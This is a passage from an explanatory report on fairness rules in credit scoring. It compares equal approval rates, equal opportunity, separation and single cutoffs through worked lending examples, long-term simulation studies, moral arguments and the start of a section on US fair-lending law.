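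A mortgage default could conceivably be that bad for a family that loses its home and savings. But many borrowers who fall 90 days behind catch up or sell the house before the lender takes it, and they lose less. An equal-rates rule would also approve applicants riskier than the current marginal borrower. If 20% of them defaulted, a default would need to be only four times as bad as a repaid mortgage is good for the harm to cancel the benefit. The result for mortgages depends heavily on how far the lender lowers its cutoff, how large the deposits are and how the lender treats borrowers who fall behind.

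A lender that makes small loans can compare the costs of default and refusal for its own customers by repeating the South African experiment. It would approve some marginal applicants at random, then ask both those it approved and those it refused about their work, income and bills a year later. Nobody who qualified under the old rules would lose a loan. A mortgage lender would find this much harder, because each loan is large and the worst losses may come years later, when house prices fall.

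## Following the effects after borrowers return for another loan

A year or two after a lender adopts equal approval rates, many of its borrowers will apply again. Their first loans will have changed their credit scores, and the lender will base its next decisions on the new scores. A calculation that covers only the first round of loans leaves out these later decisions.

Requiring equal approval rates can substantially change how many people qualify for a later loan. Suppose that for the five-band lender, a repaid loan moves a borrower up one band unless they are already at the top, a default moves them down one, and refused applicants stay where they are. Of the 250 people in A's 0.60 band who got loans because of the rule, 150 repay and reach the 0.80 band, where they qualify under the lender's original cutoff. The other 100 default and fall to the 0.40 band. Once everyone else's scores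 have changed too, 65% of group A clears the original cutoff, compared with 50% if the lender had used a single cutoff in the first round. For group B, the figure is 76% in both cases.

This good result depends on how much repaying a loan raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next one. If that chance rose only from 60% to 70%, none of the 150 who repaid would reach the lender's cutoff of 75%, and the average for all 250 extra borrowers would fall from 60% to 58%.

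In *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on repeated decisions and concluded that rules that look fair in a single round often fail to keep groups equal later, and may even increase discrimination. Researchers in this field typically write their own model of how decisions change people, so each model's assumptions deserve close attention.

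### A simulation in which both groups gain

In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, Williams and Kolter (2019) used the Federal Reserve Board's credit-score data to simulate repeated lending to Black and non-Hispanic White Americans. The simulated lender earned 0.21 on each unit repaid and lost the whole unit on a default, so it broke even at a repayment probability of about 83%. Equal approval rates harmed the White group for a time, but both groups eventually reached a higher average repayment probability than they started with. Equal opportunity also improved both groups. With no fairness rule, the White group became much better off while the Black group stagnated.

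The lender with no fairness rule planned ahead and chose a separate cutoff for each group instead of a single cutoff for everyone. It would lend at a loss to a group it expected to improve and give up on a group that would take too long to improve. In one of the paper's examples, a group that starts with an average repayment probability of at least 76% ends up at 97.6%, and a group that starts lower ends up at 61.7%. When the lender in the credit-score simulation used a single cutoff for everyone, both groups got worse and finished lower than under any other policy.

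These results come from a formula for how a group changes between rounds:

next average = β × b × m + ν × (1 − b)

Here b is the share of the group that the lender approves, and m is the average repayment probability of those people. β is slightly below 1 and represents the harm from defaults. ν is the low average repayment probability that refused applicants have when they return, whatever it was before. In the paper's example, β is 0.99 and ν is 0.2.

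With these values, the average for group A in the five-band example falls from 70.5% to 56.0% after one round of the single cutoff, but only to 65.9% under equal approval rates. Equal approval rates do better because refusals are so damaging here that a loan is better for the group than a refusal whenever the applicant has more than about a 20% chance of repaying. In Liu and colleagues' one-round model, the break-even point for borrowers was two thirds. The South African experiment suggests that refusals do harm people, but it doesn't support a fall this steep.

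Williams and Kolter describe repaid loans as a source of upward mobility, but in their formula a loan never raises anyone's chance of repaying, because β is at most 1. A group's average chance can rise only when the lender refuses people whose chance is below ν and they return with a chance of ν. This has no obvious counterpart in real lending.

The model also assumes that both groups respond to loans in the same way and that the lender estimates repayment equally well for both. If the lender's estimates are worse for one group, the groups reach the same level only in special cases. This limitation is serious because Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores are noisier for minority applicants.

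*Dynamic fairness* (2019) reaches a conclusion even more favourable to equal approval rates, using a different model in which the lender has a fixed amount to give out. In this model, even a perfectly accurate lender can create a vicious cycle that ends with one group receiving no approvals. Equal approval rates break the cycle and leave a single stable outcome, in which the groups are equal.

### Becoming equal by lending more or by lending less

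A lender can equalise approval rates by approving more people in group A or fewer in group B, and the long-run results are very different. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, analysed both options for an institution that knows exactly who is qualified, which for a lender means who will repay. In their model, people's ability to repay in the next round depends on their current ability and on how many people in their group the lender approves. Without a rule, the groups can settle permanently at different levels of ability to repay.

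Suppose the lender complies by refusing creditworthy people in group B. The groups then become equal in their ability to repay, provided that people who can repay now are at least as likely as others to be able to repay next time. But they become equal because group B moves to A's level, since the rule doesn't change which loans group A gets or how its ability to repay develops.

If the lender instead approves people in group A who cannot currently repay, the groups are not guaranteed to become equal. If they do, the population is at least as able to repay as it would have been without the rule, and the lender earns at least as much in the long run. Mouzannar and colleagues connect this to the dispute over affirmative action at universities, where critics say that admitting less qualified students eventually reduces the number of qualified people. They conclude that either side can be right,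 depending on whether the groups become equal.

As in the one-round calculation, the lender will raise A's approvals if A is a small enough share of applicants. Otherwise, it will cut B's. Small minorities therefore have a better chance of catching up without anyone else falling back, but they also face the most extra defaults in the process.

### When a risky loan pays off in the next round

A lender might have its own reasons to approve riskier applicants, if some of them come back as better customers. Valdrighi and colleagues worked out when this happens. Their lender chooses a cutoff for each group to minimise

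(1 − λ) × loss + λ × unfairness

where λ is a fairness weight between 0 and 1. The lender then applies the same cutoffs to the same people's new scores. A higher weight beats a lower one if, in this second round, it does at least as well on both loss and unfairness and better on one of them.

The condition for a higher weight to win concerns an applicant exactly at the lender's break-even point. Approving this person earns nothing on average today. If the person repays and returns with a higher score, the next loan is profitable. If the person defaults, the lender can refuse them next time. The lender's expected later gain is

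L × (p⁺ − p₀)

where L is the loss on a default, p₀ is the break-even repayment probability, and p⁺ is the applicant's repayment probability after a successful loan. The five-band lender has L = 3 and p₀ = 0.75. If repaying raises the applicant's chance to 85%, the later gain is 0.30 per applicant. It is positive whenever repaying one loan makes people more likely to repay the next. The 50 points that the simulation deducts for a refusal don't affect this gain, because a refused applicant stays below the cutoff with or without the deduction.

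Valdrighi and colleagues prove that when the condition holds for the disadvantaged group, giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice. Unfairness here means the higher of the two groups' refusal rates. The lender reduces it by approving more people in the group with that rate, without having to approve fewer in the other.

They tested the result on 500,000 simulated applicants drawn from the Federal Reserve Board's data, using 200 fairness weights. When a repaid loan added 37.5 points to a borrower's score, some higher weight beat every weight below about 0.09. That limit rose to about 0.19 when repayment added 75 points and to 0.27 when it added 150. These limits correspond to the lower cutoffs for Black applicants described earlier.

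However, the comparison counts only the second round and leaves out the lender's losses in the first. The five-band lender loses 0.20 on average now by lending to an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying. If repaying raised that chance to 80%, the lender could expect to earn 0.14 in the next round, which is less than the first-round loss. It would need further rounds to make an overall profit, and Valdrighi and colleagues leave those to future work. The first-round loss is smallest for applicants just below the break-even point, so the case for relaxing the cutoff slightly is stronger than for relaxing it a lot.

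### Raising one group's approvals or closing the gap

This result doesn't automatically support equal approval rates, because a lender can also meet that rule by refusing more people in the advantaged group. Valdrighi and colleagues tested the rule by defining unfairness as the difference between the two groups' refusal rates.

In the main simulation, where repayment added 75 points, both versions lowered the cutoff for Black applicants. The cutoff for White applicants stayed near 600 when the lender tried only to help the worse-off group, but when the lender tried to close the gap, it rose to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4. The lender's second-round loss was then lowest with no weight on fairness.

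When the lender refuses a White applicant near the cutoff, it loses the later business of someone who might have repaid and returned as a better customer. White people made up 88% of applicants, so these losses outweighed the gains from lending to more Black applicants. Closing the gap can still reduce the lender's later losses if the gains on the disadvantaged group are larger than the losses on the other group, and if the disadvantaged group doesn't overtake the other group. The simulation didn't meet the first condition.

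Valdrighi and colleagues also found that a lender's decisions can become more accurate even as its borrowers become less likely to repay. In an extreme test, repaying a loan added nothing to a borrower's score, a default took off 150 points and a refusal changed nothing. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, the average repayment probability of Black applicants fell. Its decisions became more accurate in the second round because many of the extra borrowers had defaulted and were now so unlikely to repay that refusing them was correct. The fairer policies did not increase the lender's profit. A lender that reports better accuracy after adopting a fairness rule should also check whether its applicants have become less creditworthy.

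### What a loan does to people who cannot repay it

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) show in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* that the same rule can narrow or widen the gap between groups, depending on how people respond to a decision. In each round of their model, a person either can or cannot repay, and the lender sees only a score. The lender's decision then changes the person's chance of being able to repay in the next round. Compared with refusal, approval may raise that chance by giving people a "leg-up", or lower it by weakening their motivation.

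Suppose people with the same ability to repay have similar scores in both groups, but the groups respond differently to decisions. If approval does more to help borrowers repay later loans than to weaken their motivation, and this is true for everyone, equal approval rates narrow the long-run gap in repayment or leave it unchanged. If the loss of motivation is the stronger effect, they widen the gap or leave it unchanged. The disadvantaged group stays behind in repayment in both cases.

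The groups may instead respond to loan decisions in the same way but have different scores. Zhang and colleagues study a case where people who can't repay tend to score lower in one group than in the other. If approval leaves people more able to repay later than rejection would, and the lender earns enough on good loans, equal opportunity always narrows the gap between the groups' ability to repay. Equal approval rates may also narrow it, or may overshoot and put the other group at a disadvantage. If the groups would have become equal without any rule but their scores differ, either rule creates a gap.

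In a simulation with the Federal Reserve Board's data, Zhang and colleagues assumed that getting a loan made people more likely, on balance, to be able to repay later. Equal approval rates generally led Black and White borrowers to the same repayment rate if both groups responded alike, while equal opportunity sometimes widened the gap. Inequality grew when Black applicants were less likely than White applicants to become or remain able to repay.

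The leg-up assumption is strong because it requires approval to help both people who can repay and people who can't. A borrower who defaults must be more likely to repay a later loan than if the lender had refused them. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing research on group lending, where training and good leadership among borrowers improved repayment. An ordinary lender that sends defaulters to a collection agency has less reason to expect such an improvement.

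Critics of equal approval rates consider a different case, in which a loan helps people who repay and harms people who default. Zhang and colleagues warn that in this case, slight changes in the scores or in people's responses can reverse the conclusion. Neither side can therefore settle the dispute with a general theorem about repeated lending, and a lender has to find out what happens to its own borrowers after a default.

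### Simulations with mixed or harmful results

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes simulations in which Alexander D'Amour, Srinivasan and others at Google extended Liu and colleagues' model to 100 steps. They tested equal opportunity, not equal approval rates. The rule led the lender to approve too many risky applicants in the disadvantaged group, and the group's credit scores fell further behind than under a profit-maximising policy. But the group also received significantly more loans. Srinivasan notes that the rule looks better or worse depending on whether one measures loans or credit scores.

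The Google team also found that a lender can meet equal opportunity at every step and still fail it over the whole period. The same can happen with equal approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 80% of each group's applications in one year and 50% in the next. Group A makes 100 applications in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B makes 300 and then 100. Over the two years the lender approves 57.5% of A's applications and 72.5% of B's, although it followed the rule each year. An auditor who pooled the two years would see a gap of 15 percentage points.

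Refused applicants may also stop applying. In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues report preliminary results from a simulation that includes this effect. Simulated applicants leave after two unjust refusals in a row, or after one refusal if, among the people they know, the lender is refusing more of their own group than of the other. Applicants whom the lender rightly refuses also leave. With no fairness rule, the gap between the groups in the share still applying reached 26.6 percentage points in the second round, compared with 9.4 under equal approval rates.

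By the fifth round, however, equal approval rates had the worst score on a measure of long-term unfairness, where zero is perfectly fair. The score was 0.610, compared with 0.329 under equal opportunity and 0.244 with no rule. This is weaker evidence against equal approval rates than it seems, because the rule already had the worst score in the first round, before anyone had left, and the score with no rule was low partly because disadvantaged applicants had left. Dankloff and colleagues also built some of the growing inequality into the model by making the advantaged group's finances improve five times as fast as the other group's in every round, regardless of the lender's decisions.

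*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer simulator to compare equal opportunity with a policy that aims for equal average wealth. Under equal opportunity, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender directly penalised the wealth gap, nearly everyone received a loan and the lender kept two thirds of its maximum profit. But a default in this model leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so the model omits the harm at the centre of the debate, that a loan can make a borrower poorer. Palit and colleagues therefore can't show whether lending to nearly everyone would be safe for real borrowers.

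A lender that learns only from the loans it approves may not notice that its policy is failing. In a lending simulation with ten possible credit scores, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) found that existing fairness methods could not correct unfairness in the whole population. A method designed to handle missing repayment outcomes did as well on fairness as one that was also given the outcomes of refused applicants.

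The table compares what these models assume about loans with what they imply for equal approval rates.

| Study | Assumed effect of a loan | Verdict on equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and Kolter | Protects people from the steep decline that follows a refusal | Both groups end up better off, after temporary harm to the advantaged group |
| *Dynamic fairness* | Approvals affect a group's later chances, which can create a vicious cycle | The groups reach one stable, equal outcome |
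| Mouzannar and colleagues | Left open; depends on how many people in the group get approval | Cutting B's approvals brings equality, possibly at a lower level; raising A's may not bring equality, but does no long-run harm if it does |
| Valdrighi and colleagues | Repaying raises the score and defaulting lowers it | Closing the gap raised the lender's later loss in the main simulation; raising only the worse-off group's approvals could reduce it |
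| Zhang and colleagues | Either helps or discourages borrowers, including those who can't repay | Can narrow the gap if loans help and widen it if they discourage; uncertain if loans help some borrowers and harm others |
| Srinivasan | Repaying raises the score and defaulting lowers it | Not tested; equal opportunity brought more loans but a wider credit gap |
| Dankloff and colleagues | Repaying improves finances and defaulting worsens them; refused applicants may leave | Most long-term unfairness of the rules tested, but the groups left at more similar rates than with no rule |
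| Palit and colleagues | Repaying adds wealth and defaulting costs the borrower nothing | Not tested; aiming for equal wealth did better than equal opportunity |

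## Choosing among the possible rules

A lender that gives up equal approval rates needs another rule, and the alternatives also have drawbacks. The table shows the results of four rules for the five-band lender, which has 4,000 applicants in group B and 1,000 in group A, if it follows each rule in the most profitable way. "Creditworthy" means that the person would repay, and the score changes use the earlier point values.

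| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Defaults in A | Creditworthy people refused in A | Creditworthy people refused in B | Average score change in A | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 55% | 80% | 75 | 230 | 416 | +24.4 | 2,090 |
| Equal approval rates | 80% | 80% | 175 | 80 | 416 | +20.6 | 1,940 |
| Equal opportunity | 78% | 80% | 169 | 90 | 416 | +20.9 | 1,950 |
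| Separation | 55% | 60% | 75 | 230 | 1,069 | +24.4 | 1,905 |

### The moral case for keeping equal approval rates

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* calls requiring equal approval rates "non-conservative" because it often forces a change in the status quo, regardless of what the records show about each group. Supporters see this as a strength when the records result from injustice.

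Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) set out this argument and then test it in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. They start from a framework by Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, which separates people's actual abilities from the records a decision-maker sees. Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, the potential people have at birth. Two groups with equal potential can then have different records because their lives led them to develop different abilities, or because the records measure their abilities inaccurately.

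Reuben Binns gives an example in which lenders' records show women repaying less often than men. The records could be wrong because lenders overlooked late payments by men but recorded them for women. Or the records could be right, and women could repay less often because they are more often single parents and have less money to spare. Even then, the gap in repayment may have an unjust cause.

The moral argument is the same in both cases because it depends on responsibility. People don't choose to have a biased credit record or the circumstances they grow up in, so they should not lose a loan because of either. Some differences between groups may be acceptable, and theories of justice differ on which ones. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker should equalise approval rates if and only if the groups had equal potential at birth and either the records are biased or the difference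 in abilities is unjust.

They then reject this rule with two counterexamples. The first concerns a severe disorder that all babies are equally likely to develop, except that polluted air breathed by the mother during pregnancy raises the risk. Discrimination has left one group poor and living near chemical factories, so its babies develop the disorder more often. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child regular migraines. If doctors can predict the disorder perfectly, they will treat the poorer group more often. Equalizing treatment rates would mean withholding treatment from a baby who will develop the disorder or giving migraines to one who would have been healthy. Nobody has a reason to want equal treatment rates here, even though the difference in disorder rates is unjust.

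In the second example, drones rescue people from a flood. One group lives mostly in a crowded city and the other in thinly populated suburbs, only because people slightly prefer neighbours like themselves. Sending nearly all the drones to the city would save the most lives, but people there would be perhaps ten times as likely to survive as people in the suburbs. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances here, although no injustice caused the difference. They accept that the best policy would balance equal chances against the number of lives saved.

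A loan, like the treatment, helps some people and harms others. If a lender could predict repayment perfectly, and defaulting were worse than being refused, equal approval rates would hurt at least one person and benefit no one. But real lenders can't predict perfectly. Of the 250 people in A's 0.60 band, 150 would have reason to complain about a refusal and 100 about an approval, and nobody knows in advance which people are in which group. The first counterexample therefore shows that injustice doesn't always justify equal rates, but not what to do about these 250 people. The flood is less like lending, because being rescued harms nobody.

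### Whether a loan can repair an injustice

Critics can reply that if a group has less money because of past discrimination, its members may well be owed something, but a loan they can't repay leaves them with even less. In the pollution example, the families have a strong claim to clean air or help with moving, and changing who gets the treatment would provide neither. Similarly, grants, subsidies or easier loan terms might repair an injustice that an ordinary loan would make worse.

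This reply is much stronger when the repayment gap is real than when it comes from faulty records, because extra loans do less harm if the records understate how well group A repays. Correcting the records would be better, but equal approval rates could help in the meantime. A lender that wants to use the moral argument should therefore find out whether its gap is real.

Anyone who makes this reply also has to say who would pay for the alternative. Suppose the five-band lender makes $1,000 loans, earning $100 on each one repaid and losing $300 on each default. The 250 extra loans would cost it $15,000. If it gave that money to the 250 applicants instead, each would get $60, too little to replace a $1,000 loan for someone who needs to repair a car. Grants large enough to do that would probably have to come from a government.

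Easier terms are more realistic for a lender. If smaller instalments raised repayment in the 0.60 band to 70%, the lender would lose $5,000 on the extra loans instead of $15,000. It could spend up to $40 per loan on the easier terms and still do no worse than with ordinary loans at equal approval rates. The loans would also raise borrowers' credit scores on average instead of lowering them. The lender would have to test whether easier terms would reduce defaults this much.

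Equal approval rates are also easy to check, because a regulator needs only the applications and decisions and doesn't have to wait to see which borrowers default or guess whether refused applicants would have repaid. The rule suits loans where default does the borrower little lasting harm, or where there is good evidence that the scores understate one group's ability to repay, but it is much less suitable for large loans with harsh consequences for default.

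### Keeping a single cutoff

Under sufficiency, a given score means the same chance of repayment in each group. A lender that knows an applicant's score learns nothing more about repayment from the applicant's group, so if it cares only about profit, it has no reason to set a different cutoff for each group.

The main objection is that the rule refuses a larger share of creditworthy people in one group. The five-band lender turns away 33% of the people in A who would repay, compared with 13% in B, even though its scores are accurate for both groups. Creditworthy people in A are more often in the lower bands, where the lender can't tell them apart from people who will default. The difference in refusals is therefore not evidence of a biased score, but the people refused lose as much as they would if the score were biased.

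Kozodoi and colleagues object to sufficiency for this reason and because most scoring models already roughly achieve it. A regulator that required only sufficiency would mostly approve what lenders already do. Hardt and colleagues add that a single cutoff gives a lender little incentive to predict better for a small group. If the score works badly for that group, its creditworthy members suffer most of the harm.

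Under this rule, the lender loses little or no profit and doesn't need to know anyone's group. The rule is also the safest choice for borrowers when the next people below the cutoff would probably be worse off with a loan. It is a poor choice when the lender is so strict that it refuses many people who would benefit.

### Equal opportunity in the credit-score data

The full profit comparison by Hardt and colleagues covers five policies. The most profitable sets a separate cutoff for each group, at the score where 82% of that group repays, the lender's break-even rate. The results below are percentages of that policy's profit.

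| Policy | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs chosen for profit | 100% |
| Single cutoff | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Separation | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates | 69.8% |

The equal opportunity rule cost the lender less than a quarter as much as equal approval rates. Separation, which requires both error rates to be equal across groups, cost more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted repayment best for White people and the lender could not use that extra accuracy. It had to make decisions about every group as inaccurate as those about the group whose repayment was hardest to predict, so it gave each group two cutoffs and chose randomly among the applicants between them. Under separation, creditworthy people in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan than under equal opportunity.

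Hardt and colleagues think equal opportunity gives the lender a reason to collect better data on badly predicted groups, because the lender pays for the lenient treatment of those groups. This argument is good if the lender bears most of the cost of a default, but weaker if borrowers bear much of it, because the lenient treatment includes loans to people who can't repay them.

The large difference in profit between equal opportunity and equal approval rates depends partly on how common default is. If everyone repaid, the two rules would be identical, because equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who repay, and that would be everyone. The default rates used here count default on any account. Rates for individual new loans are much lower, so using them would probably bring the two rules closer together.

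In the five-band example, equal opportunity and equal approval rates are nearly the same, with equal opportunity causing about 94 extra defaults instead of 100. Anyone who rejects equal approval rates here because of the extra defaults has almost as much reason to reject equal opportunity.

Statistics on approvals and repayment also can't show whether a lender needs such a correction. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two imaginary lenders. One scores people partly on something like the language they speak at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals their group. The other uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment and differs between groups. Most people would object more to the first lender, but the two can have the same scores, repayment rates and group differences. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to look at what goes into the score and why it predicts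 repayment.

### Testing the recommendation of separation

Kozodoi and colleagues recommend separation for credit scoring. They argue that it allows approval rates to differ when repayment rates do, and that it accounts for the different costs of wrongly refusing and wrongly approving someone. The first reason is sound, but the second is doubtful because separation compares each kind of error between groups without weighing one kind against the other.

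Researchers tested eight methods for making a scoring model fairer on seven sets of loan records, which ranged from 1,000 to 307,511 borrowers and had default rates from 4% to 33%. They compared borrowers under 25 with everyone else, so the experiments don't directly measure effects by race or sex. They trained the models on 60% of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The table shows the average change compared with an ordinary model. A positive figure in the last two columns means the gap between the groups shrank.

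| Method | Rule it aims at | Profit | Gap in approval rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing (rebalances the training records) | Equal approval rates | −23% | +66% | +61% |
| Disparate impact remover (edits applicants' features) | Equal approval rates | −11% | +5% | +5% |
| Prejudice remover (adds a penalty during training) | Equal approval rates | −4% | +12% | +9% |
| Adversarial debiasing (trains against a model that guesses the group) | Separation | −14% | +9% | +3% |
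| Meta fair algorithm (trains within a fairness limit) | Any of the three main rules | −7% | −7% | −21% |
| Reject option classification (changes decisions near the cutoff) | Equal approval rates or separation | −31% | +75% | +75% |
| Equalized odds processor (adjusts finished decisions) | Separation | −60% | +26% | −11% |
| Platt scaling (recalibrates scores within each group) | Sufficiency | −27% | −85% | −108% |

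These results don't favour separation as a target. Reweighing aims at equal approval rates, yet it reduced the gap in error rates far more than either method designed only for separation. One of those two widened the gap and lost the most profit of all eight methods. Across all the models, the measures of equal approval rates and separation were closely correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that a lender can track just one of them, and they choose separation for the reasons above.

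The way they measure separation probably explains much of the correlation. If t is a group's approval rate among people who would repay and f its rate among people who would default, their measure is

½ × |(t_A − t_B) + (f_A − f_B)|

A group's overall approval rate is also an average of t and f, weighted by the share of its members who would repay, so the two measures tend to move together. The two differences can also cancel out in the formula. If a lender's approval rate for group A was 10 percentage points lower than for the other group among creditworthy applicants, and 10 points higher among future defaulters, the lender would get a perfect score of zero despite treating both kinds of applicant differently by group.

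Kozodoi and colleagues found that lenders could bring this measure below 0.2 while losing an average of 4.9% of profit, but lost more than 35% when they reduced it to zero. However, 0.2 is a loose target. The five-band lender already scores 0.21 with a single cutoff, and seven more loans in group A would bring it below 0.2. The lender in the experiments also recovers much of what defaulters owe, losing about 28 cents on average for each euro lent to a defaulter and earning about 27 cents on each euro repaid. A lender that loses several times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should expect different costs.

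The rising cost fits a general result in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026). Xu proves that if a lender always uses the best available mix of models, each further step towards separation loses at least as much predictive usefulness as the one before. The proof measures usefulness as information about who will repay, so it doesn't give the cost in money. It suggests that a lender should look for early improvements that lose little usefulness before deciding whether to aim for full separation.

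The five-band lender can't achieve full separation by lending more in A alone. To approve 87% of A's creditworthy applicants, as it does in B, it would have to approve 57% of A's future defaulters, compared with 47% in B. The most profitable way to make both rates equal is to leave A's loans as they are and refuse 809 more people in B, of whom 653 would have repaid. The lender also has to replace a few safe borrowers in B with riskier ones, because its decisions there would otherwise be more accurate than in A. This solution is the most profitable whatever the relative size of the two groups.

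In this example, separation therefore avoids extra defaults in A only because it gives nobody in A an extra loan. Under separation, 13.6% of A's borrowers default, compared with 7.7% of B's. If a higher default rate in the disadvantaged group is a reason to reject equal approval rates, it counts against separation too.

Equal opportunity is the more useful of the two rules when a lender wants to help creditworthy people in A and can absorb some losses. It works best when the score separates people who will repay from people who won't. If the score does this poorly, the lender has to approve many future defaulters to reach the creditworthy applicants it has been refusing. Both rules are harder to audit than equal approval rates.

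### Lending until the group stops benefiting

Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the policy that is best for the disadvantaged group, as long as it doesn't cost the lender too much. The lender decides how much profit it is willing to give up, which they call δ, and then solves

maximise Δμ_A, subject to maximum profit − profit < δ

where Δμ_A is the average change in group A's credit scores. They prove that the lender should approve A's applicants from the highest score down and stop at whichever comes first, the point where further loans would lower the group's average score or the point where the money runs out.

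For the five-band lender, this means making no extra loans, because its single cutoff already approves everyone in A who gains from a loan on average, and more loans would only do harm. By contrast, the stricter lender described earlier, which loses 6 on each default, could approve the 250 people in A's 0.80 band at a cost of 100, and they would gain on average. Equal approval rates would give group A the same loans, but the lender would also refuse 200 people in B whom it had been approving, and its total cost would be 160.

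The rule therefore avoids two problems with equal approval rates. It never requires loans that are expected to harm group A on average, and it gives the lender no reason to refuse people in group B. But it doesn't guarantee equality of any kind. The five-band lender would still approve 55% of one group and 80% of the other. Someone who thinks equal access matters in itself won't be satisfied with it.

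It also depends on knowing how loans affect borrowers. Suppose the five-band lender will give up 60 units of profit, enough for 100 loans in A's 0.60 band. If a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score, the lender should make none of these loans. If repayment adds 150 points, it should make all 100, which would raise the borrowers' scores by 30 points on average. A lender that assumed 150 points when the true figure was 75 would make all 100 loans and lower the borrowers' scores by 15 points on average.

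Liu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and leave methods that are robust to errors in the outcome model to future work. A lender can apply equal approval rates without an outcome model, but it needs one to know whether they help. The outcome-based rule suits a lender that has followed its borrowers for some time, ideally including some it approved at random. It would be risky for a lender that has only the assumed point values.

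The result also depends on which outcomes the lender measures. If it counted borrowers' jobs and income as well as their credit scores, it might find that loans benefit applicants further down the list, as the South African experiment suggests.

### Separate cutoffs and better predictions

A lender can also use a lower cutoff for one group without trying to equalise overall approval rates. In *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) tested this for people in lower-income neighbourhoods, using a sample of US credit records from 2000 to 2021. They defined a neighbourhood as lower-income if its median income was less than 80% of that in the surrounding area, and counted people as creditworthy if they did not fall 90 days behind on any account over two years.

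The simulated lender lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan. With a single cutoff, it approved 85% of creditworthy people in lower-income neighbourhoods and 91% elsewhere. The researchers then lowered the cutoff in lower-income neighbourhoods until the two approval rates matched. They left the cutoff elsewhere unchanged, so nobody lost a loan. This is a form of equal opportunity in which the lender may only add approvals.

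Closing the gap reduced the lender's simulated profit by about 0.6%. In lower-income neighbourhoods, the share of residents who were approved and would repay rose from 58.6% to 68.2%, while the share who were approved and would default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%.

The extra borrowers repaid about 84% of the time, compared with 60% in the five-band example. With Liu and colleagues' point values, a loan would raise their credit scores by about 39 points on average. The effect on the lender's profit is small, but its direction is unclear. At four units lost per default, the added loans in these figures would make a small profit, which is hard to reconcile with the reported loss of 0.6%.

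Lower cutoffs look much better here than in the five-band example partly because the two kinds of neighbourhood were more alike. The lender had to close a gap of 6 percentage points among creditworthy people, compared with about 20 in the example. The researchers also left out anyone who was already 90 days behind on a debt. A lender with many such applicants would probably see more defaults after lowering its cutoff.

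Meursault and colleagues also compared an older kind of scoring model with a newer one that combines many decision trees. The newer model predicted default better everywhere but hardly narrowed the gap between neighbourhoods, which was about 7 percentage points with the older model. Blattner and Nelson had also found that better modelling alone did not fix the problem. However, the lender earned slightly more with the newer model and separate cutoffs than with the older model and a single cutoff.

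A lender could therefore introduce a lower cutoff when it upgrades its model, so that the profit gained from the upgrade offsets the profit lost to the lower cutoff. The lender would still earn more from the new model without the lower cutoff, but it may find it easier to give up part of a gain than to accept a loss.

Lenders can also move the cutoff only part of the way. Meursault and colleagues tried moving it one third and two thirds of the way, which gave smaller improvements at a lower cost. A partial move is useful when the first people below the old cutoff are fairly safe and those further down are not. It would help less in the five-band example, where everyone just below the cutoff has the same 60% chance of repaying and even the first extra loan lowers scores on average.

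The study assumes people would repay a new loan as reliably as their existing debts, and it pools borrowers from many lenders. It also doesn't track what happened to anyone's finances. A lender with recent data should repeat the comparison on its own applicants and check how often people just below its cutoff repay.

Better data could help creditworthy people in group A without loosening the standard for them, as Blattner and Nelson's model with more precise scores suggested. In the five-band example, suppose new information, such as a record of regular rent payments, split A's 0.60 band into 125 people with an 80% chance of repaying and 125 with a 40% chance. The lender could then approve the first 125 under its existing cutoff. It would earn 25 more, and the new borrowers' credit scores would rise by an average of 30 points. This approach would lead to 75 fewer defaults than equal approval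 rates, although the lender would still refuse 50 creditworthy people in the other half of the band.

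## Checking what lending law allows

A US lender is probably breaking federal law if it sets a lower cutoff for Black applicants than for White applicants to approve the same share of both. No federal lending law requires equal approval rates, but a lender that uses one cutoff and approves Black applicants much less often may still have to justify the gap, which can be a warning sign of discrimination.

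The two most important federal statutes are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers all consumer and business credit, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured by a home or used to improve one. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance.

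### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. A lender does this if it demands a higher score from women, or if it deliberately uses another feature as a stand-in for sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral policy hurts one group more than another without a good enough reason. Someone who sues over disparate impact doesn't have to prove intent.

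The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employment case. From 1977, Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, extended the idea to lending as the "effects test". *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reprints the old official commentary. Under that commentary, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be illegal unless it met "a legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less unequal effects.

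An impact case usually has three steps:

1. The person suing identifies a policy and shows that it causes worse results for a protected group.
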